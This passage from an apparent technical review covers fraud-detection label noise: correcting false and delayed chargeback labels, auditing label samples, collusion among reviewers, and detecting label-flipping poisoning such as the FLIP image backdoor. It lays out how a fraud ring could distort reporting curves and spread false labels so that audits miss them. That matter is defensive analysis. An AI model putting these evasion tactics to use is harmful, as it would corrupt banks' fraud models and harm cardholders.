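The first table of 10,000 payments has an ε01 of 0.5% and an ε10 of 25%. With these error rates, the formula changes a "fraud" label to 0.995/0.745, or 1.336, and a "legitimate" label to −0.005/0.745, or −0.0067. The corrected labels for the 199 recorded frauds and 9,801 recorded legitimate payments sum to exactly 200, the true number of frauds. The formula corrects averages but cannot identify which 49 fraud labels are false.

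Because fraud is rare, the result depends heavily on ε01.

| ε01 used | ε10 used | Estimated frauds (true number 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25% | 200 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 187 |
| 0% | 25% | 265 |
| 1% | 25% | 134 |
| 5% | 25% | −430 |

An error of half a percentage point in ε01 changes the estimate by about a third, while an error of five points in ε10 changes it by 6%. The negative figure in the last row matters because Dhama suggests that ε01 is typically 5% to 15%. That range is believable for the share of recorded frauds that are false, but if 5% to 15% of all legitimate payments were labelled as fraud, a bank would have far more fraud labels than it does.

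A bank that combines this formula with the weights must also avoid counting missed frauds twice. The 25% used here includes frauds labelled legitimate because nobody reported them. If the weights already account for unreported and late labels, ε10 should cover only labels that arrived and were wrong.

The rates can come from an audit or from the results of contested disputes, but they go out of date when people change their behaviour. Suppose an audit finds an ε01 of 0.5%, and false disputes then double. The bank would record 248 frauds, 98 of them false. Using the old rate in the formula, it would estimate 266 frauds, although there are still 200, and wrongly conclude that theft had risen by a third. Dhama recognises that strategic disputes make the error rate depend on people's incentives, but his formula treats it as fixed.

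### Could a bank train without waiting?

Dhama argues that his estimator would let banks train on data that are days old instead of months old. He describes the cost of waiting d days as

total error = C/p(d) + νd,

where p(d) is the share of labels that have arrived, C reflects how informative the labels are, and ν is the speed at which fraud patterns change. The first term falls as labels arrive and the second rises as the data age. His formula for the best waiting time gives zero days in all three of his worked cases, which are a typical card network, one where fraud changes ten times faster, and real-time payments.

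A wait of zero days cannot be the best answer, because no labels have arrived by then, so p(d) is zero and the total error is infinite. The formula is an approximation for when fraud changes slowly compared with the value of new labels, which is not true in any of the three cases. Minimising the total error exactly, with the same parameters, gives waits of about 31, 10 and 29 days.

Those numbers are not a good guide for a real bank either. Dhama defines ν as the average squared change per day in a payment's probability of fraud, and sets it at 0.001 for slow change. But if the fraud rate stays at 1%, the average squared change cannot exceed 0.02, and at his rate it would reach that limit in 20 days. The error from ageing therefore cannot keep growing linearly for a month, although the equation assumes it does.

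The comparison with ordinary training is also weak. Dhama says that a typical network without his estimator must wait 77 to 120 days. His first calculation for ordinary training also gave a negative wait, so he added a new rule to wait until a bias of 5 percentage points has fallen to 0.5, which takes log(10)/0.03, or 77 days. The 120 days come from what he calls "industry experience". Because he uses different rules for the two methods, the claimed gain of two to four months doesn't measure the estimator's benefit. A bank with a good correction for late labels could probably still train somewhat earlier.

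### Approving a few payments at random

The most direct way to learn about declined payments is to approve a small random share of them. Suppose a bank declines 10,000 payments a month, averaging €80, and 4,000 of them are thefts. If it approves 1% at random, it lets through about 100 payments, including 40 thefts, and loses €3,200. If thieves already get 6,000 payments past the model each month, the experiment raises total fraud losses by about 0.7%.

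From the 100 payments, the bank could estimate that between 30% and 50% of its declines are thefts. It would also have evidence that the model turns away thousands of honest purchases a month. But the bank would learn little about small groups of customers from one month, because a group that accounts for 2% of declines would contribute only two payments.

Random approval has a large advantage over Dhama's estimator, because the bank sets the approval probability and therefore knows the correct weight. The bank can also vary the probability, for example by approving 5% of payments just above the decline threshold and 0.2% of those with the highest scores. It could limit its losses by excluding payments over €500 from random approval, but it would then learn nothing about declined payments above that amount.

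These approvals still need correct labels. At an approval rate of 1%, each approved payment represents 100 declined ones, so an unreported theft would enter the training data as 100 legitimate payments. The bank should therefore contact the cardholders soon after these payments, which also avoids most of the delay.

A bank can get some information without letting any thefts through. It can ask a random sample of cardholders whether they attempted a payment it declined, or use cardholders' own reports of attempted fraud, which Dhama mentions as an extra source of labels. This would fail if the person answering is a thief, as when the account belongs to an invented identity.

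### Measuring a model while labels are missing

A bank also has to evaluate the model it already uses. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) separates two conditions for having a label at a given time: someone must have supplied it, and its delay must have passed. Whether someone supplies it may depend on the model's decision, as with declined payments, or on a random audit.

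If labels arrive late for reasons unrelated to the model or the true answer, measurements of performance are out of date but otherwise unbiased. But if the model's decisions determine which labels exist, the measurements are biased however long the bank waits. Auditing a random share b of cases gives an unbiased measurement from a smaller sample. Prati and de Faria simulate a lender that eventually learns the outcome of every loan it approves and audits a random share b of those it rejects. This is much like a bank approving some suspect payments at random.

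One method counts each unlabeled case according to its predicted probability of fraud until the label arrives. Suppose 1,000 payments are waiting for labels. The model flagged 100 of them, with an average fraud probability of 60%, and the other 900 average 2%. The expected number of frauds is 60 among the flagged payments and 18 among the rest, so the estimated recall is 60/78, or 77%. When a label arrives, it replaces the estimate for that payment.

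This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 60% of payments given a 60% probability are fraudulent. The bank has to check calibration on labels that have already arrived. If fraudulent payments are confirmed sooner than legitimate ones, those labels contain too many frauds and the probabilities will be too high. If b is zero, the bank has no labels for rejected cases and cannot check calibration on them. In experiments on synthetic data and four real datasets, the correction recovered recall in some real settings but only partly corrected precision and other measures.

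When fraud is rare, a sample of payments may also contain none, which leaves recall undefined. In a segment where 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, the latest 1,000 payments contain no fraud about 14% of the time. If labels for the latest 500 have not arrived, the chance of having no confirmed fraud rises to 37%. Some software reports undefined recall as zero, which could set off an alarm about a model that is working normally.

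A change in the fraud rate can also look like a change in the model. A model with 80% recall that wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate payments has a precision of 62% when fraud makes up 1% of payments, but only 24% when it makes up 0.2%. Prati and de Faria therefore monitor recall and the false-positive rate, which do not depend on how common fraud is. In their tests, this avoided the extra false alarms raised by detectors based on the overall error rate.

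### Warning signs that need no labels

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, lists seven kinds of proxy, or indirect sign, that a bank can monitor before labels arrive. Applied to card payments, they might look like this:

| Proxy | What a bank could monitor | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Score distribution | Share of payments with high scores | New frauds that get low scores |
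| Feature drift | Changes in amounts, countries or shop types | Thieves who imitate normal purchases |
| Uncertainty | Share of scores near the threshold | Mistakes the model makes confidently |
| Disagreement between models | Payments that two models score differently | Errors both models learned from the same labels |
| Operational signs | Customer calls, alert backlogs | Frauds that customers do not notice |
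| Outcome maturity | Early fraud labels, scaled up for those still to come | Changes in how quickly people report |
| Automatic stand-ins for labels | Cards blocked after an alert | Frauds that never raise an alert |

Card blocks arrive much sooner than most chargebacks, judging by the delays that Nguyen and colleagues measured.

Solozobov implemented three of the seven kinds of proxy and tested them on about 590,000 transactions from the public IEEE-CIS fraud dataset. He introduced artificial changes and hid the labels for 30 to 180 days. The combined proxies detected every change that affected the payments' features, but none in which the features stayed the same while their relationship to fraud changed. No method can detect this second kind of change from features alone, and banks face it when thieves learn to imitate ordinary customers.

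Monitoring features and scores can also miss label manipulation. If a fraud ring falsely disputes ordinary purchases, the features and scores may look normal until the bank retrains on the false labels. Solozobov notes that delay makes this worse, because a bank may use poisoned labels before discovering the problem.

Solozobov also proposes a sufficiency score, which combines how complete, recent, reliable and representative the bank's evidence is. After 60 days without labels, the score fell to 0.418 with no change in fraud and to 0.242 when the relationship between features and fraud had changed. Both are below the minimum of 0.5, so a bank could not tell from a low score alone which situation it was in. He says that nobody can observe a loss of reliability without labels, so a real bank probably could not calculate the lower figure in time to use it.

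Common thresholds can also be too insensitive for fraud. Many financial firms use the Population Stability Index, which divides scores into bands and adds up

(new share − old share) × log(new share / old share)

across the bands. They typically treat a value above 0.2 as a significant change. If the share of payments with high scores doubles from 2% to 4%, and the bank uses just two bands, the index is only 0.014. The share would have to reach about 12% to trigger the alarm. A bank should therefore monitor the high-score band separately.

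Estimating performance from the model's own probabilities has a related weakness. According to Solozobov, one widely used open-source method typically overestimates performance when fraud patterns change, because it assumes that the probabilities are still calibrated. If the model assigns a 1% fraud probability to payments involving a new type of theft, the method will estimate that almost none of them are fraudulent and report high recall, even though the model misses nearly all of the fraud.

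### Misleading the maturity curve

All corrections for late labels assume that past reporting times are a good guide to current ones. An attacker who changes reporting times can break that assumption without changing the final label of any real theft.

Suppose a segment normally produces 100 fraud labels a month, 30 of them within 30 days. A fraud ring buys goods there and quickly disputes 50 of its own purchases, so 80 of the segment's 150 labels now arrive early. When the bank updates its maturity curve, the share arriving within 30 days rises from 30% to 53%. The ring then stops disputing purchases and begins stealing. If there are again 100 thefts to report, 30 labels arrive in the first month, and the bank divides them by 53% and estimates only 56 frauds.

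Slow disputes have the opposite effect. If the ring files its 50 disputes just before the deadline, the share of early labels falls to 20%, and the bank will later estimate 150 frauds when there are only 100. Someone could use this to make a competing merchant look risky. A thief can also delay reports from real victims, for example by changing the contact details on a stolen account so that the victim doesn't receive warnings. If only 15 of 100 labels arrive within 30 days and the bank still expects 30%, it will estimate 50 frauds.

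Dhama warns that sudden changes in reporting make his correction unreliable, but he does not consider attackers who cause them. The examples here are based on arithmetic, not observed attacks.

A bank can make this harder by keeping separate curves for cardholder disputes and its own fraud reports, since a ring that files disputes may not affect both equally. It can also leave overturned disputes out of the curve and compare each month's labels after 7, 14 and 30 days with those of earlier months. If there is a sudden change, the bank should investigate the new reports before it updates the curve, although the cause could also be a faster dispute form in the bank's app.

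## Auditing a sample of labels and the sources that issue them

To correct for false labels, a bank needs error rates, which it can estimate with a label audit. Reviewers judge a sample of cases again, and the bank compares their answers with the recorded labels. Algorithms that score how suspicious each label is can help choose which cases to review, but only a random sample gives an error rate with a known margin of error. The bank can also compare the sources of its labels, for example to see whether one investigator closes far more cases than colleagues with similar work.

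### Drawing the sample

Reviewers need the bank's target in writing before they see any cases, because whether a label is false depends on that target. The bank should also choose payments at least 120 days old, or the audit will count late labels as wrong.

Suppose a bank has ten million payments, 20,000 of them labelled as fraud. A simple random sample of 400 would probably contain one fraud label or none. The bank therefore samples the payments with each label separately, and may divide them further by segment, source of the label and amount. These groups are called strata. When the bank combines the results, it weights each stratum by its share of the ten million payments.

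The bank must choose cases at random within each stratum. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a study of how to audit model outputs, separates what the audited labels alone establish from what random sampling adds. If reviewers check 400 of the 20,000 fraud labels and find 60 false, the other 19,600 could all be true or all be false. Without random sampling, the bank knows only that between 0.3% and 98.3% of the 20,000 labels are false.

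### Judging cases afresh

Reviewers should not see the old label or the model's score, because either could sway them in unclear cases. A chargeback form in the file would reveal the label, so someone else should remove the form, the ruling and any investigator's notes, and leave the delivery records, device data and earlier purchases. If reviewers contact cardholders, they should ask the same neutral question about disputed and undisputed payments.

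Two reviewers should judge each case separately. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 18% of cases and agree on a wrong answer in 1%. A third, equally accurate reviewer can settle the disagreements, which gives the same 2.8% error rate as the three-worker majority vote described earlier. In practice the rate will be higher, because reviewers tend to make the same mistakes when the evidence is misleading.

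An audit that relies on one expert cannot measure that expert's mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of synthetic labels for e-commerce, estimated from a 400-case audit that expert review cut its label error from 9.5% to 2.1%. The 2.1% estimate depends on the expert being right about every conflicting case, which the study could not test with a single annotator.

### Estimating ε01 and ε10

Suppose the reviewers find that 60 of 400 randomly chosen chargebacks have false fraud labels. The estimate is 15%, with a 95% margin of

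1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) = 3.5 percentage points,

so the false share is probably between 11.5% and 18.5%. This is the share of recorded frauds that are false. To calculate ε01 and ε10, the bank also needs to audit payments labelled as legitimate.

| Recorded label | Payments | Audited | Found wrong | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 20,000 | 400 | 60 | 3,000 |
| Legitimate | 9,980,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 9,980 |

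These figures imply about 27,000 true frauds, of which 9,980 have the wrong label, so ε10 is 37%. The 3,000 false fraud labels are spread over almost ten million legitimate payments, so ε01 is only 0.03%.

The estimate of ε10 is very uncertain because it rests on only three thefts. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 63%. Reviewer mistakes could matter even more. If reviewers wrongly call one legitimate payment in 1,000 a theft, they will report about three thefts in 3,000 payments even when there are none. The bank should therefore investigate every apparent missed fraud a second time.

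It can also choose its 3,000 reviews better. The model's score can help select cases, as long as the reviewers don't see it. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 missed frauds are among the 200,000 highest-scoring payments labelled as legitimate. Neyman allocation, a rule from 1934, assigns reviews in proportion to

stratum size × √(p(1 − p)),

where p is the expected error rate in the stratum. The high-scoring group would get about 660 reviews instead of 60. This reduces the typical error in the estimated number of missed frauds from about 5,800 to 3,300, an improvement that would otherwise take about 9,300 reviews. A poor guess of p makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, provided that every stratum gets some random reviews.

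Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, update the guesses as the audit proceeds. They tested their method on 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya in which experts had already checked the species. The method needed a median of 603 reviews to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points, compared with 814 when it chose records at random. A standard formula that assumes the worst case required 4,154. The savings shrink when all strata have similar error rates.

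Their main method also lets an auditor look at the results after every review and stop at any time. Ordinary intervals do not allow this, because an auditor who keeps looking has many chances to stop at a misleading result. Lin and colleagues also tried a method that takes less work but lacks this protection. Its intervals were meant to contain the true value 95.5% of the time. The final interval did so in 96 of 100 runs, but only 71 runs had intervals that contained the true value at every check.

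### How many labels to check

An auditor may simply want to know whether there are any false labels. If a share p of labels is false, the probability that a random label is correct is 1 − p, and the probability that n random labels are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one false label, that probability must be no more than 5%, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| False share of labels | Labels to check |
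|---|---|
| 3% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every false label they meet. If they recognise only half, the bank needs about twice as many reviews.

A small attack can easily escape such an audit. In an earlier example, a ring filed 101 false disputes and made a safe segment look riskier than a dangerous one. If those disputes are among the bank's ten million payments, the number of reviews needed to find them depends on where the bank looks.

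| Sample drawn from | Share that are the ring's labels | Labels to check |
|---|---|---|
| All payments | 0.001% | About 297,000 |
| All 20,000 fraud labels | 0.5% | 592 |
| The 201 fraud labels in the ring's segment | 50% | 5 |

Even the middle row is too optimistic. If 15% of all fraud labels are false, 592 reviews will turn up about 89 false labels. Only three of those come from the ring, and they may look no different from the rest. In the ring's segment, however, half the fraud labels are false, which stands out against 15% elsewhere.

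Stratifying helps only if the false labels are concentrated in one of the strata. If the bank divides its chargebacks by amount and the ring's purchases cover all amounts, the ring raises the false share in each stratum by about 0.4 percentage points, which is too little to detect with a few hundred reviews. An attacker who knows the strata can also spread the false labels across them, so it makes sense to stratify differently in each audit, for example by merchant type one month and account age the next.

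### How old an audit can be

A bank uses audits of past payments to make decisions about current ones. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes a rule for when audits are recent enough to let a model approve or block payments without human review.

In Deng's framework, the model may approve payments below one score and block those above another, and analysts review the rest. Analysts also audit a random share of the payments that the model would handle by itself, and their answers arrive after a delay. The framework allows an automatic action only if

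upper bound on the error rate + (assumed change per period × average age of the audits) ≤ risk limit.

The bank must judge in advance what change to assume. Deng proves that without such an assumption, no amount of past auditing can guarantee the current error rate, because thieves might have changed their methods since the last labels arrived.

In one decision from the IEEE-CIS payment data, the bank had 6,643 audits, on average 15 days old, of payments that the model would approve. The audits found 85 frauds, which put the upper bound on the fraud rate at 1.906%, just below the 2% limit. The framework allowed automatic approval because the example assumed that the rate had not changed since the audits. If the example had assumed that the rate rose by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day, the framework would have ruled out that score threshold.

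Deng tested the framework on later data from three public datasets. The percentages below show what share of transactions the framework let the model handle alone, depending on how fast the bank assumed risk could rise.

| Assumed rise per period, as a share of the risk limit | IEEE-CIS payments (daily) | European card payments (hourly) | Bitcoin transactions (time steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
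| 1% | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The columns use different periods and risk limits, so they do not show which dataset is safest to automate. A fourth dataset, of synthetic account applications, still allowed 99.2% automation at the highest rate of change, although Deng had expected it to allow no automation.

More auditing reduced total work only up to a point. On the IEEE-CIS data, raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% cut the share of payments that needed a person from 27.0% to 23.2%, because the extra evidence allowed more automation. At an audit rate of 30%, the audits themselves pushed the share up to 37.6%.

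The framework's decisions depend heavily on the assumed rate of change. In one simulation, the true error rate was slightly above the limit. The framework wrongly allowed automation in up to 61% of cases when the bank assumed half the true rate of change, and in almost all cases when it assumed no change. Deng simulated the audits and delays, and treated the datasets' own labels as correct. The results therefore show how the age of an audit affects decisions, but not how well the framework would work if cardholders lied to the auditors.

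### Comparing the sources of labels

A bank can compare sources without judging any cases again.

| Source | Rates to compare | Innocent reason for an unusual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Disputes per payment, share later reversed | Card details that keep leaking |
| Merchant | Disputes per payment, share later reversed | A confusing name on statements |
| Issuer | Fraud reports per payment, share of disputes reversed | Different customers or policies |
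| Investigator | Share of cases closed as legitimate | Easier cases |

Policy alone can make labels differ widely between sources. British banks used to decide for themselves how often to refund customers whom scammers had tricked into making a bank transfer. The Payments Association's *Unveiling APP fraud trends* reports that TSB refunded 88% of losses in 2023 and Monzo 17%. According to Payment Expert (2026), TSB was again among the most generous banks in 2024 and Monzo among the least. The Payment Systems Regulator concluded in its *APP scams performance report* (2026) that, before refunds became mandatory in October 2024, outcomes "depended heavily on the customer's bank". A model that used refunds as fraud labels would have learned the banks' refund policies as well as patterns of fraud.

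Small sources also produce extreme rates by chance. He and Loh deal with this in their method for finding merchants and drivers with too many suspicious customers, and the same calculation works for disputes. Let s be a merchant's disputes, t its payments, p the overall dispute rate and M the average number of payments per merchant. The adjusted rate is

(s + Mp) / (t + M),

which pulls small merchants towards the overall rate. The score is the difference between the adjusted rate and p, divided by √(p(1 − p)/t). If p is 0.5% and M is 1,000, two merchants might look like this:

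| Merchant | Payments | Disputes | Raw rate | Adjusted rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10% | 0.59% | 0.04 |
| B | 4,000 | 60 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 7.2 |

Merchant A's raw rate is higher but provides almost no evidence. Merchant B's score would be extraordinary if its disputes were independent, but a single data breach can cause dozens of related disputes. In He and Loh's data, scores reached 20 to 30 in periods without an attack, so they set their alarm threshold at 40. A bank should base its threshold on its own months without an attack.

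Bursts of disputes and links between accounts are more informative than single disputes. During one wave of abuse at Grab, about 16% of users who paid with a promotion were fraudsters, but the share was over 91% among those whose drivers had unusually many customers paying with promotions. He and Loh argue that fraudsters can create accounts cheaply but have few places to turn the proceeds into money. A ring that wants to corrupt labels has a similar problem, because it must concentrate its disputes on the segment it wants to misrepresent. A burst of disputes from accounts that share devices is therefore a good reason to audit that segment, though the cause may be a breach.

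### Dawid–Skene and colluding reviewers

If several reviewers judge the same cases, their agreement can show who is reliable even when nobody knows the right answers. The standard method is the Dawid–Skene model of 1979, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends when annotators make different kinds of mistakes. The model estimates how likely each answer is to be correct, uses those probabilities to estimate each reviewer's error rates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

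Suppose reviewer A is right 95% of the time, B and C are each right 60% of the time, and half the cases are fraud. A calls a case fraud, while B and C call it legitimate. A majority vote would label it legitimate. The odds in favour of fraud, however, are

(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.40 / 0.60)² = 8.4,

a probability of 89%, so the model sides with A.

It can find these accuracies from agreement alone, assuming that the reviewers are independent and that each is equally accurate on both kinds of case. If u is twice a reviewer's accuracy minus 1, then u is 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B and C, and two reviewers agree on a share (1 + u₁u₂)/2 of cases. A agrees with B and with C 59% of the time, and B and C agree 52% of the time. The product u₁u₂ is therefore 0.18 for each pair that includes A and 0.04 for B and C. The square of A's u is 0.18 × 0.18 / 0.04, or 0.81, which gives an accuracy of 95%. The calculation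 also assumes that the reviewers do better than guessing, because three reviewers who were wrong as often as these are right would have the same agreement rates.

Two reviewers provide only one agreement rate, which is not enough to estimate both reviewers' accuracies. *InstanT* (2023) proves that three informative labels per case are necessary and sufficient to identify the error rates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two model annotators, so it started the calculation from 400 human labels.

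Collusion can reverse the method's results. If B and C copy each other, they agree 100% of the time, and the same arithmetic gives each of them an accuracy of 100% and A only 59%. The model assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent given the true answer. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves, for a related problem, that three labels no longer suffice when that kind of independence fails. It often fails in payment records, because a chargeback and an issuer's fraud report may both repeat the same cardholder's claim.

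Hostile reviewers do less harm if they don't coordinate. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of them adversarial. With three labels per item, majority voting was right 81.2% of the time and Dawid–Skene 88.2%. With seven, accuracy rose to 91.0% and 97.0%. Dawid–Skene can make use of an annotator who is wrong more often than chance by learning to reverse their answers.

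### Hidden test questions

An employer can also check reviewers directly by mixing in cases with known answers, called gold questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A worker who labels 400 items would get 20 gold questions. That is enough to expose someone who guesses, but it would miss someone who falsifies labels only for one merchant's payments, unless the gold questions include that merchant.

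Employers reuse test questions, so workers who share notes can recognise them. In the earlier example of ten colluders among 100 workers, only 2.6% of ordinary items went to two or more colluders. If a test question goes to half of all workers, at least two colluders will see it 99% of the time. The colluders can answer repeated items carefully and falsify the others.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini built a system that uses a browser plug-in and a shared server to detect likely test questions, even when the employer randomises them or generates them automatically. In their experiment, workers spent more time on the flagged questions but did not neglect the others, so overall quality rose. These workers did not use their knowledge of the tests to submit bad labels.

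A bank can test its investigators with old cases in which later evidence showed whether fraud had occurred. It should use each case only once and update the dates, or staff will recognise it. Such tests favour clear cases, because the bank must be sure of the answer, so a bribed investigator could pass every test and still falsify labels in doubtful cases.

### Too few observations per source

Most cardholders file few disputes, which limits what any statistical check can reveal about them. In *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud*, Butt (2026) studied a similar problem on Bitcoin-OTC, a network where traders rate one another. Half the traders had received at most two ratings. Butt replaced 20% of the traders with simulated cheats and calculated the best possible F1, a score that combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only when both are perfect.

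In Butt's data, honest traders received positive ratings 90% of the time. Cheats who behaved well most of the time received them about 70% of the time. With two ratings per trader, the best F1 is 0.451. A detector can reach it by flagging everyone with at least one negative rating, which catches about 51% of cheats but also flags 19% of honest traders. Only about 40% of the flagged traders are cheats. (Butt describes a different rule, which flags traders who are more likely than not to be cheats, but that rule would give an F1 of only about 0.16.)

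More ratings raise the limit. These figures are averages over eight kinds of attack.

| Ratings per trader | Calculated limit on F1 | F1 of Butt's detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.487 | 0.494 |
| 2 | 0.573 | 0.545 |
| 3–5 | 0.640 | 0.576 |
| 6–10 | 0.723 | 0.589 |
| More than 10 | 0.883 | 0.672 |

The detector slightly exceeds the limit in the top row, so the limit is not exact. The calculation assumes that ratings are independent and ignores links between traders, so a detector that used those links might do better.

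Comparing each rater with their own past behaviour did not help. Only 45.7% of raters had given three or more ratings, and the method's AUC was 0.596, compared with 0.749 for Butt's main detector. A bank has the same problem with a customer who has filed one dispute, but an investigator who closes hundreds of cases a month provides enough data for a useful comparison.

### Disputes that the evidence cannot settle

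Suppose a cardholder disputes the €59 online game, and the records show that someone bought it on the cardholder's own phone. The cardholder could be lying or honestly mistaken. Adding reviewers would not help determine which, because they would all see the same evidence.

If the bank wants to find stolen cards, the "fraud" label is false whatever the motive, so the auditor can correct it. If the bank wants to find abuse, the auditor cannot tell whether the label is true, because that depends on the motive. The same uncertainty affects any estimate of how many false labels are deliberate.

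Sometimes reviewers cannot rule out theft, for instance if malware could have controlled the phone, and they should then be able to answer "undetermined". If they find 60 false labels among 400 chargebacks and cannot decide another 40, the false share in the sample is between 15% and 25%. A larger sample would reduce the sampling error but not the uncertainty from undecided cases. To reduce that, the bank needs new evidence, such as a record that the buyer kept playing the game after the cardholder reported the card stolen, though even that would not show who was playing.

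## Searching the training set for suspicious labels

A random audit estimates how many labels are false, but reviewers may have to check thousands of labels before they find one from a small attack. A search test gives every label in the training set a suspicion score, so the bank can review or delete the highest-scoring cases. Most of these tests need no trusted labels, because they compare each label with the payment's features and with the other labels, some of which may also be false.

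### Four tests on eight payments

Suppose a bank has eight payments, and payment 4 is a legitimate purchase recorded as fraud. In the distance between two payments, a difference of €100 counts as much as a difference of 100 km.

| Payment | Amount | Distance from home | Recorded label | Disagreeing neighbours | Class-average score | Out-of-fold fraud probability | Spectral score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
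| 1 | €100 | 100 km | Legitimate | 1 of 3 | −8.3 | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | €200 | 100 km | Legitimate | 1 of 3 | −7.3 | 15% | 0.5 |
| 3 | €100 | 200 km | Legitimate | 1 of 3 | −7.3 | 35% | 0.5 |
| 4 | €200 | 200 km | Fraud | 3 of 3 | 6.4 | 15% | 54.1 |
| 5 | €800 | 800 km | Fraud | 0 of 3 | −8.3 | 80% | 1.3 |
| 6 | €900 | 800 km | Fraud | 0 of 3 | −8.2 | 90% | 3.4 |
| 7 | €800 | 900 km | Fraud | 0 of 3 | −8.2 | 90% | 3.4 |
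| 8 | €900 | 900 km | Fraud | 0 of 3 | −8.3 | 95% | 6.5 |

For each payment, the neighbour test finds the k most similar payments and counts how many have a different label. With k = 3, all three of payment 4's neighbours have a different label from it. Payments 1 to 3 each have one neighbour with a different label, because payment 4 is among their three nearest.

The idea dates from the 1970s. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, used it to repair labels after an attack. If a large enough share of a case's neighbours have the same label, their method gives the case that label too, so it would change payment 4 to "legitimate". Flipping 20% of the labels, chosen to do the most harm, multiplied a simple classifier's error by 2.8 to 6.0 on three datasets, and relabelling removed nearly all of the increase. But each training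 set had only 100 examples, the defenders had trusted data to choose k, and relabelling did slight harm when there was no attack. The method also assumes that flipped cases lie far from correctly labelled cases with the same label.

The class-average test computes the average features of each recorded class. A payment's score is its distance from its own class's average minus its distance from the other class's average. Only payment 4 has a positive score, so it is closer to the other class's average. Its false label also pulls the fraud average from €850 and 850 km down to €720 and 720 km. A trimmed version of the test drops the 20% of payments in each class that are furthest from the class average, then recomputes it. Here it would drop payment 4 from the fraud class and restore the correct average.

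*Confident Learning* (2019) introduced the method of the same name, which compares labels with a model's predictions. The bank divides the payments into several parts, called folds, and predicts each fold with a model trained on the others, so a payment's own label cannot influence its prediction. The threshold for each class is the average probability that the model assigns to that class among payments labeled with it. Here the thresholds are 74% for fraud and 80% for legitimate. Payment 4 is labeled fraud, but the model assigns it an 85% probability of being legitimate. This exceeds the 80% threshold, so the method counts the label as a probable error and estimates that one in five fraud labels is false. The method assumes that error rates depend only on a payment's true class.

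Spectral tests examine one recorded class at a time. They find the direction in which its members vary most and give high scores to members far from the average in that direction. SPECTRE, a method from 2021, first makes an estimate of the normal variation that a few planted examples cannot easily distort. Spectral scores are hard to compare between classes, so a defender usually deletes the same share of each class. Deleting the highest-scoring payment from each class here would remove payment 4, but also payment 2 or 3, whose labels are correct.

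### Features that never saw the labels

Dey and Islam tested such audits against FLIP, the backdoor that changes only labels. They separately varied the features, the test and the rule for deleting images, then retrained the model on the remaining images to measure how much of the attack survived.

They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random false label gets a higher suspicion score than a random correct one. This is the same measure as AUC, applied to finding false labels, so random guessing still gives 0.5. They also used AUPRC, for which random guessing would give about 0.03, because 3% of the labels were false.

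The features came from neural networks that turn each photograph into a list of numbers. One network was trained on the poisoned labels. Another, DINOv2, is a public model trained on images without labels. A third, used as a control, was trained on the correct labels, which a real defender would not have.

| Source of features | Neighbour test, dog–cat (AUROC) | Trimmed class-average test, truck–deer (AUPRC) | Trimmed class-average test, dog–cat (AUPRC) |
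|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on poisoned labels | 0.546 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2 | 0.967 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Model trained on correct labels | 0.995 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(In each pair, the attacker wants the model to mistake the first class for the second when the trigger is present.)

The poisoned model's features are nearly useless because training moves mislabelled images towards their false class. If an image of a dog is labelled "cat", the model learns to give it features similar to those of cats, so its neighbours are cats and the label looks correct. The control shows that the poison causes the problem, since the same type of network produces excellent features when its labels are correct.

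This finding applies to tests that compare an image with its label, which activation clustering does not do. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups. On the dog–cat pair, its AUROC within the class that contained most of the false labels fell from 0.903 with the poisoned model's features to 0.122 with DINOv2's. It relies on structure that the poisoned model creates while learning the backdoor, which DINOv2 never learned.

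### The cost of deletion

The paper that introduced FLIP recommends SPECTRE as a defence. Dey and Islam confirmed that SPECTRE stops the attack on the truck–deer pair, but it has to delete a fifth of the data to do so. These results are averages over three training runs.

| Pair | Audit | Images deleted (of 50,000) | Accuracy on normal images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck–deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
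| Truck–deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck–deer | Class-average | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog–cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog–cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog–cat | Class-average | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The class-average audit used DINOv2 features and deleted about 6% of the images. To catch 90% of the false labels on the truck–deer pair, it would have to delete 69 correctly labelled images, while SPECTRE would have to delete 8,555.

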